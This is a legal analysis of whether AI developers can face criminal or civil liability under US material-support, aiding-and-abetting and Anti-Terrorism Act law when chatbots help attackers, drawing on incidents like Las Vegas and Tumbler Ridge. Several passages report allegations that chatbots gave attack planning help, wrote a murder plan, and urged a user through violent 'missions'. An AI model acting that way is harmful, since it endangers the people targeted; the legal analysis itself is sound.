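# Material support and incitement law applied to AI model developers

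## The question, the incidents behind it and the legal terms

American law punishes people who help others commit violence, and it lets victims sue them. Legislatures and courts wrote nearly all of those rules with human helpers in mind, such as the friend who lends a gun or the bookkeeper who moves money for a terrorist group. Since 2025, state officials and injured families have tried to apply them to developers, the companies that train AI models. The question is whether a developer can be held liable when its model gives an attacker answers that might have led to charges against a person who gave them.

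Four attacks made this a practical question. On 1 January 2025 a US Army soldier died and seven people were injured when his rented vehicle exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Police said he had asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, questions while preparing, and OpenAI replied that it had given him only public information, along with warnings. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University, and one victim's widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In May 2025 a man died bombing a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. Federal prosecutors, who charged a second man with supporting him, said the bomber had consulted an AI chat program. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, eight months after OpenAI had banned her account,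 according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

Plaintiffs in such cases argue that the chatbot's assistance would bring liability if a human had supplied it, according to Tone (2026) in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone writes for FIRE, a free-speech group, and opposes broad liability.) The comparison is a fair starting point, but prosecutors charge a human helper for both what he did and what he had in mind while doing it. A model is not a legal person, so nobody can charge or sue it. The developer is a legal person, but in many cases nobody who worked there had read the conversation before the attack. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, calls the result a potential accountability gap, in which there are victims and damage but no obvious person to punish.

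Much also depends on whether the answers gave general information, such as a textbook account of a subject, or operational help. Operational help is assistance that a person can use in planning or carrying out an attack, such as a plan fitted to one user's stated target. Going by OpenAI's reply, the Las Vegas conversation contained general information. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports a newer suit that alleges operational help, claiming that ChatGPT wrote a "personalized plan" for a North Carolina woman to murder her husband.

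### Criminal and civil liability

In a criminal case, the government prosecutes, seeks punishment and must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. A court can fine a company or put it on probation, but cannot imprison it. In a civil case, the injured person, or sometimes a state, sues for money or for an order to change a practice, and usually needs to show only that the alleged facts are more likely true than not.

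The same event can lead to both criminal and civil cases. Florida's attorney general accuses OpenAI of facilitating the university shooting, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. The attorney general has opened a criminal investigation of the company and also sued it in June 2026. Eight more states filed civil suits on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main claim is that OpenAI promised the public, and especially parents, that its products were safer than they were. This claim doesn't require proof that ChatGPT helped any particular attacker, so it is probably easier to win, but a win would settle little about responsibility for violence.

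Criminal and civil law both distinguish the person who commits a wrong from the person who helps. If a friend draws a burglar a plan of the house, the burglar has primary liability and the friend has secondary liability. Federal criminal law treats the friend as if he had committed the burglary himself, but prosecutors must prove more about his state of mind. According to Just Security, they typically have to show that a defendant accused of aiding and abetting took an affirmative step to further the crime, with the purpose of seeing it succeed.

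A prosecutor or plaintiff can pursue a developer in two ways. They can treat the company as the user's helper, which usually requires proving a good deal about what the company knew or wanted. Or they can treat it as a wrongdoer in its own right for building or running a dangerous product badly, in which case a less guilty state of mind may be enough.

### The ladder of mental states

The Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have drawn on, ranks four mental states from most to least blameworthy. A shopkeeper who sells a ladder to a burglar can have any of the four.

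| Mental state | What it means | The shopkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | She wants the result | She sells him the ladder because she wants the burglary to succeed |
| Knowledge | She is practically certain of the result, whether or not she wants it | He has told her which house he will rob tonight, and she just wants the sale |
| Recklessness | She sees a serious, unjustified risk and goes ahead | His questions make her suspect a burglary, and she sells anyway |
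| Negligence | She misses a risk that a careful person would have seen | Any careful shopkeeper would have grown suspicious, and she never does |

Courts treat wilful blindness, where someone deliberately avoids learning an incriminating fact, much like knowledge. A shopkeeper who covers her ears when a customer starts to explain why he wants a ladder would be treated much as if she had heard him. Strict liability requires no guilty state of mind. If the ladder has a defective rung and the buyer falls, the seller may have to pay however careful she was. Several of the suits against developers rest partly on strict liability, treating a chatbot as a defective product.

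Not every rule about helpers requires purpose. One of the federal terrorism-support statutes punishes anyone who knowingly aids a foreign group that the Secretary of State has designated as terrorist, even if they hope that no attack will follow. Because the required mental state differs from rule to rule, the same facts may make a developer liable under one rule but not another.

Recklessness is the mental state for which a company's own records matter most, and Just Security collects three cases that show its limits. In one, Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, arguing that executives knew of the design flaw and put savings first. The jury acquitted the company. In another, a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company or its engineers, and instead charged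 the backup driver, who had been watching a streaming device.

The third case, *People v. Knoller*, had the opposite outcome. Marjorie Knoller kept two powerful dogs in a California apartment building. The dogs had threatened or attacked people or other dogs about 30 times, and she had ignored advice to muzzle and train them, before they killed a neighbour. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder. The California Supreme Court held that malice for this crime required awareness that her conduct endangered another person's life, but not a desire to hurt anyone.

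Knoller differs from the carmakers mainly because she had received specific warnings and disregarded them. A developer has had that kind of warning if its staff have read a user's plans, but not if it knows only that some fraction of its users must be dangerous. The analogy is loose because dogs and fuel tanks injure people directly, whereas a chatbot's answer can cause harm only if somebody decides to act on it.

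### Causation

That decision matters to causation, the link between what the defendant did and the injury. A court first asks whether the harm would have happened anyway. OpenAI's point about Las Vegas is relevant here, because if the soldier could have found the same material with a search engine, the model's answers may have made no difference. The court then asks whether the link is close enough to make blame fair, which depends mostly on whether the harm was foreseeable. Courts often hold that another person's deliberate crime breaks the link, unless that crime is the very danger the defendant should have guarded against.

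Tone argues that the maker of a model that can discuss any topic has far less reason to foresee a particular bombing than the publisher of a guide to bombing a particular building, even if a reader could get the same text from both. This seems right when nobody at the company has seen the conversation, but the argument is much weaker once an employee has read and understood it. A charge of criminal aiding and abetting avoids part of the difficulty, because the prosecutor does not have to prove that the crime would have failed without the helper.

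### Where the lawsuits stand

As of 5 December 2026, no reported judgment holds a developer liable for violence committed by a user. But many suits have been filed. Tone cites a tracker that had counted nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers by August. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) reported more than 50 suits against OpenAI in early September, after 30 new complaints from survivors of Tumbler Ridge. Many of the other suits concern suicide, self-harm or bad advice, where the user is also the victim.

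The violence cases are mostly at an early stage, where the main event is the motion to dismiss, a defendant's request that the judge end the suit before the two sides have gathered evidence. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether the law would then provide a remedy. If it would not, the claim fails, though the plaintiff often gets a chance to rewrite the complaint. Otherwise, the parties exchange documents and question witnesses, and the plaintiff must still prove the claim. A judge who lets a case proceed has therefore not decided what the chatbot wrote or what resulted from it.

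A 14-year-old Florida boy died by suicide after heavy use of a Character.AI chatbot, and his family sued Character.AI and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the family's claims to proceed. The companies settled in January 2026 (Axios, *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does*, 2026), so no jury decided whether either was responsible.

Some motions to dismiss do not address whether the defendant did anything wrong. In its motions in the Tumbler Ridge suits, OpenAI argues that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). If the judge agrees, the families will lose only their American forum. The Canadian Press reports that in the latest order in those suits, on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep all of the shooter's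 chat logs sealed. She set their release for 8 December, except for the conversations about weapons and explosives. Families have brought a separate group of cases in San Francisco, most of them about self-harm. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) described the basic question of OpenAI's responsibility as still open on 1 December.

### Hosted and open-weight models

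All of these suits involve hosted models. A hosted model runs on computers the developer controls, so every question and answer passes through them. The developer can keep records, screen conversations with software, close accounts and change the model quickly. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The developer doesn't see the conversations and can't recall the copies. Users can also retrain a copy until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Some companies release both kinds of model. OpenAI runs ChatGPT and also published the weights of two smaller models in August 2025.

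A company that hosts its model has the means to notice and stop an attacker, but a plaintiff will cite those means to argue that the company knew, or should have known, and did too little. A company that publishes its model's weights gives up most of its power to prevent misuse, but doing so also removes much of the evidence that could tie the company to a given attack. Some arrangements fall between these two, such as when a second company hosts a published model. That company then holds the records, and the original developer may never learn who the users are.

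### Five hypothetical cases

Real incidents mix facts that the law treats separately: what the developer knew, who the user was, who controlled the model and what the model wrote. This report uses five invented cases to consider these facts separately.

In *the stranger case*, an unknown user asks a hosted chatbot a series of questions that each look ordinary, gets answers, and then carries out an attack. Before the attack, no filter flags the conversation and no employee reads it. OpenAI describes the Florida State University shooting in roughly this way. It told a federal court that it could not have known what the shooter planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow disputes that the company was so innocent.

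In *the flagged-account case*, the developer's systems and staff detect that a user is planning violence. They close the account and tell no one, and the user attacks. The Tumbler Ridge shooting is close to this case. Dupré writes that OpenAI's leaders debated whether to alert the local police and decided against it, and that the shooter opened a second account. The hypothetical does not include a second account.

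In *the designated-customer case*, a member of a foreign terrorist organization has an account with a hosted service and gets operational help from it. A foreign terrorist organization is a foreign group that the US Secretary of State has designated as terrorist. Liability under the terrorism-support statutes depends heavily on whether the developer knows who the customer is.

In *the downloaded-model case*, a terrorist group downloads an open-weight model, retrains it and uses it offline to prepare an attack. The developer has never dealt with the group, has no record of its questions and has no account to close.

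In *the urging-model case*, a chatbot tells a user to commit violence without being asked. The complaint is about encouragement more than information, so a model that supplied no useful facts could still be at issue. A father's suit against Google makes a broadly similar allegation. According to Tone's summary, the suit alleges that the company's Gemini model coached his son through a series of violent "missions" that ended in the son's suicide.

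## Material support for terrorism

Two federal statutes punish people who help terrorists, and neither requires an attack to take place. The first, 18 U.S.C. § 2339A, dates from 1994 and the second, § 2339B, from 1996, according to *Terrorist Material Support* (Doyle, 2023), a guide written for Congress. Both forbid giving "material support or resources", and both punish an attempt or conspiracy as heavily as the completed act. A prosecutor doesn't have to show that the support made any difference, so a developer could not defend itself by showing that a search engine would have given the same answer.

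### The elements of each offence

Section 2339A of the U.S. Code's *Title 18* makes it a crime to provide support while knowing or intending that someone will use it to prepare or carry out one of several dozen listed crimes, or to conceal an escape afterwards. The recipient can be anyone, including someone with no group or cause. Prosecutors also use the section against domestic groups. According to the Justice Department's *Grand Jury Charges Four Members of Anti-Government Group with Terrorism Felonies*, a grand jury charged each of the four with this offence over an alleged plot to set off bombs in Southern California on New Year's Eve.

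Section 2339A covers only support for the crimes it lists. These include hostage taking, attacks on aircraft and mass transit, and several kinds of bombing, but not ordinary shootings, which are usually a matter for state law. The shootings that are covered mostly involve federal officials or federal buildings. If a chatbot helped someone plan a shooting like the one at Florida State University, its developer would probably fall outside § 2339A, regardless of what the developer's staff knew.

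Section 2339B punishes support for a group. According to the text in PolicyRisk's *Providing Material Support or Resources to Designated Foreign Terrorist Organizations*, supporters must act knowingly, and must know either that the Secretary of State has designated the group or that the group engages in terrorism. They don't have to want or even expect violence. The reason, according to a House committee report that Doyle quotes, is that support is fungible. If a donor pays for a group's clinic, the group can spend its own money on attacks.

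| | § 2339A | § 2339B |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the support | Anyone | A foreign terrorist organization |
| What the supporter must know | That someone will use it for a listed crime (intending this also suffices) | That it goes to the group, and that the group is designated or engages in terrorism |
| Longest prison term | 15 years | 20 years |
| Longest term if someone dies as a result | Life | Life |

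Companies can commit both offences. Doyle explains that "whoever", the word that opens each section, normally includes corporations, and that a corporation is criminally liable for crimes its officers, employees or agents commit within the scope of their jobs and for its benefit. The fine for a federal felony can reach $500,000 or twice the gain or loss from the crime, whichever is greater. Victims cannot sue under either section, but some can sue under a separate statute, the Anti-Terrorism Act.

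### Whether a model's answer is support

Material support means any service and any property, "tangible or intangible", apart from medicine and religious materials. The statute's examples include weapons, lodging, false documents and communications equipment. Two other examples, "training" and "expert advice or assistance", come close to describing what a chatbot does, and Congress defined both in 2004.

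"Training" is teaching "designed to impart a specific skill, as opposed to general knowledge". A history of explosives would be general knowledge, while lessons that correct a user's mistakes until he can build a device would teach a specific skill. A developer could argue that nobody designed the lesson, because the model composed it in reply to a prompt. A prosecutor would answer that the definition depends on the instruction's purpose, and that step-by-step instruction is plainly meant to teach a skill. No court has had to choose between these readings.

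"Expert advice or assistance" is advice or assistance "derived from scientific, technical or other specialized knowledge". This fits a model's answer better because the definition depends on where the advice comes from and doesn't require a human expert to give it. A model's advice on chemistry, software or logistics draws on specialized knowledge in the ordinary sense, even if much of that knowledge is also available in libraries.

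Congress did not define "service". A developer that hosts a model for customers seems to provide a service in the everyday sense, and access to the model might also count as intangible property. The developer will therefore rarely be able to rely on the definition of support as a defence. Its defence will usually depend on who received the help and what the developer knew.

### *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*

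The Supreme Court's main decision on § 2339B concerned people who wanted to teach peaceful methods. The Humanitarian Law Project, an American human rights organization, and other plaintiffs wanted to help the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) in Turkey and the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, both designated groups. Their plans included training PKK members to settle disputes through international law and to petition the United Nations. No one had charged them with a crime, but they sued for a ruling that the Constitution protected their plans.

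In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), the Supreme Court ruled six to three against the plaintiffs. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that teaching someone to use international law imparts a specific skill, and that advice on petitioning the United Nations derives from specialized knowledge. If those lessons qualify as material support, it is hard to see how a tutorial on explosives or on evading surveillance would not. The Court also confirmed that a supporter must know about the group's connection to terrorism but need not intend to further the group's terrorism.

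On free speech, the majority accepted the government's view that even peaceful help can further violence. The PKK might use negotiations to buy time for rearming, and outside help might make it look more legitimate. But the majority distinguished coordinated from independent speech, so the plaintiffs could still say and write what they liked about the PKK as long as they did not do so under its direction or in coordination with it. The Second Circuit later illustrated this distinction in *United States of America v. Ullah* (2026). A journalist who decides for herself to call the Tamil Tigers freedom fighters commits no crime, but the result would change if she took orders from them.

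Justice Breyer dissented, joined by Justices Ginsburg and Sotomayor. He thought the government had shown no real link between lessons in peaceful advocacy and terrorist violence. He also objected that the concern about legitimacy had no clear limit, since independent praise may lend a group legitimacy too. He would have allowed punishment for this kind of speech only where the speaker knew or intended that it would assist the group's terrorist acts. For speech, his rule would have made § 2339B much more like § 2339A.

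A hosted model is hard to place on either side of the majority's line. The developer offers it to everyone, as a publisher offers a book, but each answer goes to one person who asked for it, much like the lessons the Humanitarian Law Project wanted to give. I think the lessons are the closer comparison when the person asking acts for a designated group, although the plaintiffs in 2010 knew exactly who their students would be, and a developer may not know who is asking.

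Free speech law offers little protection for operational help. In January 2026 the Fourth Circuit ordered the acquittal of Ali Al-Timimi, a Virginia man who had urged others to help the Taliban after the attacks of September 2001. Bloomberg Law's *Taliban Support Conviction Tossed on First Amendment Grounds* (2026) reports that the court ruled this way because his words neither urged a concrete criminal plan nor gave operational assistance for a crime. The second reason would not apply to a tailored attack plan from a chatbot, because the plan would be operational assistance.

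### Lone attackers and the "personnel" rule

Most attackers known to have consulted a chatbot acted alone, and § 2339B often doesn't cover such people even when a foreign group inspired them. The listed forms of support include "personnel," and a person can supply himself. Under § 2339B(h), however, he must work under the group's "direction or control" or help to run it. Someone who acts "entirely independently" to advance the group's goals doesn't count as personnel.

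Akayed Ullah set off a pipe bomb in a New York subway tunnel in December 2017 and told detectives he had done it on behalf of the Islamic State (ISIS). He had watched its videos but had never been in touch with it. In April 2026 the Second Circuit voted 2–1 to reverse his § 2339B conviction but left his life sentences for the bombing in place. The majority reasoned that a person can't work under the direction of a group that doesn't know he exists. It also rejected the prosecutors' argument that the bombing was a "service" to ISIS, because the Supreme Court had limited that word to concerted activity.

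Judge Menashi dissented, arguing that ISIS deliberately broadcasts orders to strangers, so a man who hears the order and obeys it has acted under the group's direction. Beck, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. v. Ullah and the Problem With the 'Lone Wolf'*, agree with him. Three of the four are former federal prosecutors, and they warn that investigators will lose a way to intervene before an attack. They also point to a conflict with the Seventh Circuit, which upheld the conviction of Thomas Osadzinski, a Chicago student who wrote a script to spread ISIS propaganda. The court upheld it even though prosecutors offered no evidence of direct contact with the group. By July both sides in Ullah's case had asked the full Second Circuit to rehear it.

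The majority's reading of the text is more persuasive. Anyone who sets out to advance a group's goals must have learned them somewhere, so the exclusion for independent actors would cover almost nobody if hearing a broadcast were enough to lose it. Under the majority's reading, a developer who helps a lone sympathizer is usually not helping the group. Even under the Seventh Circuit's approach, prosecutors would have to prove what the developer itself knew.

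An AI agent working for a terrorist group would probably not be "personnel", because the term covers "individuals", which ordinarily means human beings. Knowingly supplying the agent to the group could still count as providing a service.

### Two suppliers in Palm Springs

Section 2339A does cover support for lone attackers, as the Palm Springs prosecution shows. According to the Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, Guy Edward Bartkus, who bombed the fertility clinic in May 2025, believed that people should not be born without their consent, and Daniel Park, of Washington state, allegedly shared his views. Bartkus belonged to no designated group. Prosecutors charged Park with providing and attempting to provide material support to terrorists, which carries a maximum sentence of 15 years.

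The affidavit alleges that Park shipped Bartkus about 180 pounds of ammonium nitrate, which can be used to make explosives, and then stayed at his home from 25 January to 8 February. The two men ran "experiments" in a garage where investigators later found bomb-making chemicals. Days before the attack, Park paid for another 90 pounds. Bartkus also got help from an AI chat application, where, according to its records, he researched how to make powerful explosions three days before Park arrived.

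The legal difference between these suppliers is what they knew rather than what they supplied, because information can be material support just as chemicals can. Park allegedly knew Bartkus, shared his ideology and worked beside him, and a jury could have inferred from this that Park knew what the chemicals were for. Nothing in the department's account suggests that anyone at the AI company knew Bartkus existed. A closer comparison for the company would be an unsuspecting merchant who sold Park the chemicals.

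Even if an employee had read the January conversation, that alone would probably not have satisfied § 2339A, which requires knowledge that someone will use the help for a listed crime. Miners, students and novelists ask about explosions too. If Bartkus had named the clinic and the employee had let the model go on answering, the developer's position would have been much closer to Park's.

No court tested the case against Park. Newsday reported his death in federal custody in June 2025, a few weeks after his arrest.

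### The designated customer and the stranger

If a developer doesn't know that its user belongs to a designated foreign terrorist organization, it has not knowingly supported the group, and § 2339B doesn't apply. If the responsible staff learn that the user is acting for the group and keep the account open, the company risks prosecution from then on. Prosecutors would need to connect the help to the organization, since a member might also use a chatbot for his own purposes. Help with an attack plan for the group would easily meet that test.

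If the company knows whom it is serving, its help doesn't have to be operational to count as material support. Translating the group's letters or fixing its payroll software would also be a service. The Second Circuit upheld the conviction of a doctor who had promised to be on call to treat wounded al-Qaeda members. This makes § 2339B unusual among the rules that might reach a developer, because a model could refuse every question about violence and the company could still break the law by serving the customer.

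The case is harder when staff have only a suspicion, such as a name that resembles one on a list. Whether that amounts to knowledge depends on how courts treat wilful blindness and on whose knowledge counts as the company's. The statute doesn't require a developer to investigate. Banks that become aware they hold a designated group's funds must retain them and report them to the Treasury or face a civil penalty of at least $50,000 per violation, but Congress put no similar duty on companies that provide software. The safest response to a credible match is to close the account, and the same caution has led social media platforms to remove lawful posts.

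Under § 2339B(c), the Attorney General can also ask a court to order a company to stop when it appears to be violating the section or about to violate it. This doesn't require a conviction. For a developer that had received a warning and kept serving the account, such a request seems a likelier first step than an indictment.

In the stranger case, charges under both statutes fail because nobody at the company knew that the user planned a listed crime or acted for a designated group. The company may have known that some of its many users must be terrorists, but not that this help would go to this crime. If that general knowledge were enough, prosecutors would have a case against most phone companies as well. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) similarly argues that general knowledge that a model gives dangerous advice is probably not enough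 for aiding and abetting.

### The growing list of designated groups

The reach of § 2339B depends on a list that the Secretary of State can lengthen without an amendment from Congress. In February 2025 the State Department added eight Latin American criminal organizations, including the Sinaloa cartel, MS-13 and Tren de Aragua. *Trump list of US-designated 'foreign terrorist organizations' in Latin America* (Verza, 2026) notes that the label had been reserved for groups that use violence for political ends, such as al-Qaeda, and that the Trump administration wanted to pressure the gangs and anyone it sees as aiding them. Verza counted 22 designated groups in Latin America and the Caribbean by 13 November 2026. The department has also added groups elsewhere, including four far-left European groups in November 2025.

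The cartels probably add more to a developer's legal risk than you would expect from their number. They run large businesses that involve shipping, accounting, recruitment and software, and people routinely use AI models for these tasks. Before 2025, a company that knowingly helped a cartel with its bookkeeping risked prosecution under drug and money-laundering laws. It now also risks prosecution for supporting terrorism, and prosecutors would not have to connect the bookkeeping to any particular crime.

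The US government sanctions some groups as terrorists without adding them to the list of foreign terrorist organizations. On 13 November, the Treasury sanctioned Los Mendoza and Los Huistas as terrorists, while the State Department designated Los Lorenzanas as a foreign terrorist organization, according to *Treasury and State Department Designate Three Guatemalan Drug Trafficking Groups as Terrorists* (Nagle, 2026). Of the three, only Los Lorenzanas became covered by § 2339B. For the other two, the main risk to a company comes from sanctions.

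### Terrorism sanctions

Sanctions penalties can apply to a company that didn't know whom it was serving. Under an executive order from September 2001, the Treasury can freeze the assets of people and groups it lists as terrorists, and Americans may not provide them with goods or services without permission. A wilful violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Civil penalties require no proof of knowledge or intent. As of 2025, the maximum civil penalty per violation was $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater.

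In 2019 Apple paid $466,912 to settle a case under a separate sanctions programme for drug traffickers, after hosting apps from a Slovenian company on the Treasury's list. Its screening software had failed to match "SIS DOO" with "SIS d.o.o.", the form on the list. On similar facts, the developer in the designated-customer case could owe a penalty even if the customer had deceived all of the developer's staff, though the Treasury considers a company's precautions when it sets the amount.

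Developers may have a defence under the exemption for informational materials. Congress barred the President from using the main sanctions statute to regulate the import or export of information, in any format, and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exemption to block restrictions on TikTok. The Treasury has long read the exemption as covering only materials that already exist in finished form when the transaction takes place, such as books, and not made-to-order work such as business consulting. Unless a court rejects that reading, the exemption probably doesn't cover an answer that a model composes for one customer, even though the answer is information in the ordinary sense. The exemption is more likely to cover published weights, since they are complete before anyone downloads them.

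The exemption also belongs only to sanctions law. It would not protect a developer from a charge under § 2339A or § 2339B.

### Lafarge, and the absence of a case against a developer

The United States first prosecuted a corporation for material support in 2022, under § 2339B. That October, Lafarge, a large French cement maker, and its Syrian subsidiary pleaded guilty in New York to conspiring to support ISIS and the al-Nusrah Front, another designated group. They had paid the groups about $6 million in 2013 and 2014 to keep a plant running in northern Syria, and had tied some of the payments to how much cement they sold. They agreed to pay about $778 million in fines and forfeiture.

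Lafarge's executives wanted to protect a business, and the case shows that a commercial motive is no defence. An AI company would be in a comparable position if a sales manager knew that a cartel was behind a profitable account and kept it open. But the case is little help in judging a company whose staff have no such knowledge. Lafarge's managers had negotiated with the groups through intermediaries, so their knowledge was easy to prove. And because the company pleaded guilty, no appeals court examined how far the statute extends.

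As of 5 December 2026, no prosecutor appears to have charged an AI developer with material support. The closest development is Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting, announced on 21 April (SiliconANGLE, *Florida attorney general issues subpoenas in ChatGPT probe over FSU shooting*, 2026). That is a state investigation, and only federal prosecutors can bring charges under § 2339A or § 2339B.

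## Civil liability for aiding an act of terrorism

The main provision of the Anti-Terrorism Act, 18 U.S.C. § 2333(a), lets US nationals injured by an act of international terrorism sue those responsible for three times their losses. The injury can be to property or a business. In April 2026, a US shipping company sued Iran and several Chinese banks over missile damage to a cargo ship (Fisch, Junck and colleagues, *Litigation Under the Antiterrorism Act*, 2026). Plaintiffs have ten years to file, so a developer could face a suit over a 2026 attack as late as 2036.

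### Which attacks the Act covers

The Act defines international terrorism as a violent or dangerous act that would be a crime under American law and that appears intended to intimidate civilians or influence a government. The act must also take place mainly abroad or cross national borders in some way, for example because the attackers operate from another country. Attacks inside the United States can therefore qualify, and victims of the September 11 attacks have brought many suits under the Act. *Litigation Under the Antiterrorism Act*, an earlier review by Evangelista, Fisch and colleagues at the same law firm, is too narrow in describing the Act as covering only attacks outside the United States.

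For about 25 years the Act did not mention helpers, and several appeals courts concluded that victims could not sue them. Congress changed this in 2016 with the Justice Against Sponsors of Terrorism Act. Victims can now sue anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance", or who conspires with the person who commits it. But a claim against a helper also requires that a designated foreign terrorist organization committed, planned or authorized the attack.

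This condition appears to exclude the attacks in Las Vegas, Florida, Palm Springs and Tumbler Ridge, since nobody has publicly linked a designated group to any of them. The three American attacks also seem to lack the necessary foreign element.

Attackers who admire a designated group but have no contact with it will often fall outside the Act too. The man who killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016 had pledged allegiance to ISIS, and victims sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit upheld the dismissal of one of the suits, partly because the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged that ISIS committed, planned or authorized the shooting. A plaintiff might respond that a group authorizes an attack when it publicly calls on strangers to carry one out. The dissenting judge in Akayed Ullah's case made a similar argument about working under a group's direction,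 but the majority disagreed.

The designated group does not have to carry out the attack itself. In *Atchley v. AstraZeneca UK Limited* (Judge Pillard, 2026), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, accepted an allegation by victims of the Iraqi militia Jaysh al-Mahdi that Hezbollah, a designated group, had planned and authorized the militia's attacks. Designating Latin American cartels widens the Act's reach further. If a cartel used a chatbot to plan an attack on an American in Mexico, the victim could meet the condition. The victim would still have to show that the cartel's violence appeared intended to intimidate civilians or influence a government, not just to make money.

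A victim can avoid the condition by claiming that the company itself committed an act of international terrorism, for instance by giving material support. The company's own conduct must then fit the definition, including the apparent purpose to intimidate or influence. Evangelista's review describes the bar for such claims against corporations as relatively high, and a claim over a chatbot sold for general use would have trouble meeting it. Most victims of domestic attacks will have to rely on state law instead.

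Foreign developers can also argue that American courts lack jurisdiction over them. This defence has become less reliable since June 2025, when the Supreme Court approved a more flexible test for jurisdiction in a terrorism case against the Palestine Liberation Organization. Evangelista and colleagues report that a federal judge has since relied on that ruling to keep foreign companies in a suit against Lafarge.

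### The bookkeeper in *Halberstam v. Welch*

In 2016, Congress told courts to follow a 1983 D.C. Circuit decision, *Halberstam v. Welch*, instead of defining aiding and abetting itself. Bernard Welch, a burglar, had killed Michael Halberstam, a Washington doctor, during a break-in. Halberstam's widow sued Welch's partner, Linda Hamilton, who had kept his books and helped turn stolen goods into wealth that looked legitimate.

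Welch had not told Hamilton where the jewellery and antiques came from, but he went out alone at night, and the couple had grown rich with no other source of income. The court inferred that she knew she was helping with some kind of property crime, and it regarded violence as a foreseeable risk of such crime. It therefore held her liable for the killing, although she did not know it would happen.

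The decision set out three elements, which the Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) later summarized:

1. The person whom the defendant helps must commit a wrongful act that causes an injury.
2. When giving the help, the defendant must be generally aware of playing a role in something illegal or wrongful.
3. The defendant must knowingly and substantially assist the wrong.

Courts use six factors to help decide whether assistance was substantial. Hamilton's case shows how the factors work, and courts can also apply them to a chatbot that helps plan an attack.

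| Factor | Hamilton | The developer of a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the act assisted | A burglary business, which needed someone to disguise the proceeds | An attack, for which technical advice may be essential |
| Amount of assistance | Regular bookkeeping and correspondence | Anything from one answer to a detailed plan |
| Presence at the scene | None | Usually none |
| Relation to the wrongdoer | His live-in partner | A company with one account among millions |
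| State of mind | She knew enough to infer crime | Depends on what staff learned, which is often nothing |
| Duration | Five years | Often days or weeks |

### *Twitter v. Taamneh*

On 1 January 2017, Abdulkadir Masharipov killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul on behalf of ISIS. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting the attack. The family alleged that the companies had knowingly let ISIS recruit, raise money and spread propaganda on their platforms for years, had used algorithms that recommended ISIS material to likely viewers, and had profited from advertisements beside it. A federal appeals court let the suit proceed, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in May 2023.

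The Court accepted that ISIS had committed a wrong and that the companies knew they were playing some part in its activities, so the dispute was over whether they had given knowing and substantial assistance. Justice Thomas wrote that to aid and abet, a defendant must take a conscious, voluntary and culpable part in someone else's wrongdoing. Otherwise, bystanders and people who deliver a criminal's mail would also be liable.

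He then concluded that the defendant must have assisted the attack that injured the plaintiff, so general help to ISIS was not enough. The helper need not know every detail of the plan, and can be liable for foreseeable consequences, as Hamilton was. But the family had not alleged that ISIS or Masharipov used the platforms to plan the attack. Their theory would have made the companies liable for every ISIS attack worldwide.

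The family argued that the companies did more than tolerate ISIS, because their algorithms actively brought its videos to viewers. The Court treated the algorithms as part of the platforms' infrastructure. They matched all content to users in the same way, and so appeared "agnostic" about what it was. The companies had given ISIS no special treatment and had screened little or no content before users uploaded it. After building the system they had, at most, "stood back and watched". The Free Speech Center's *Twitter v. Taamneh* quotes the Court's comparison with phone companies, which the Court said we would not normally accuse of aiding a drug deal, even if their conference-call feature made the deal easier.

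The family's remaining complaint was that the companies had failed to remove ISIS. Courts rarely treat a failure to act as aiding and abetting unless the defendant had a separate duty to act, and the family had identified no duty to cut off customers who misuse a communications service.

The Court did not require a fixed amount of knowledge or assistance, and strong evidence of one can make up for weaker evidence of the other. A court can more easily infer that the defendant was culpable if the help contributed directly to the attack, but if the link is remote, the plaintiff needs evidence of intentional and substantial help. For example, a court could more easily infer culpability from giving an attacker the keys to the target building than from once selling him a phone.

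This trade-off matters for AI because operational help can provide the link that was missing in the Reina case. Pillard reads *Taamneh* to mean that a close link might have existed if ISIS had used the platforms to plan or coordinate the shooting. A saved conversation in which an attacker plans his attack is evidence of that kind of use.

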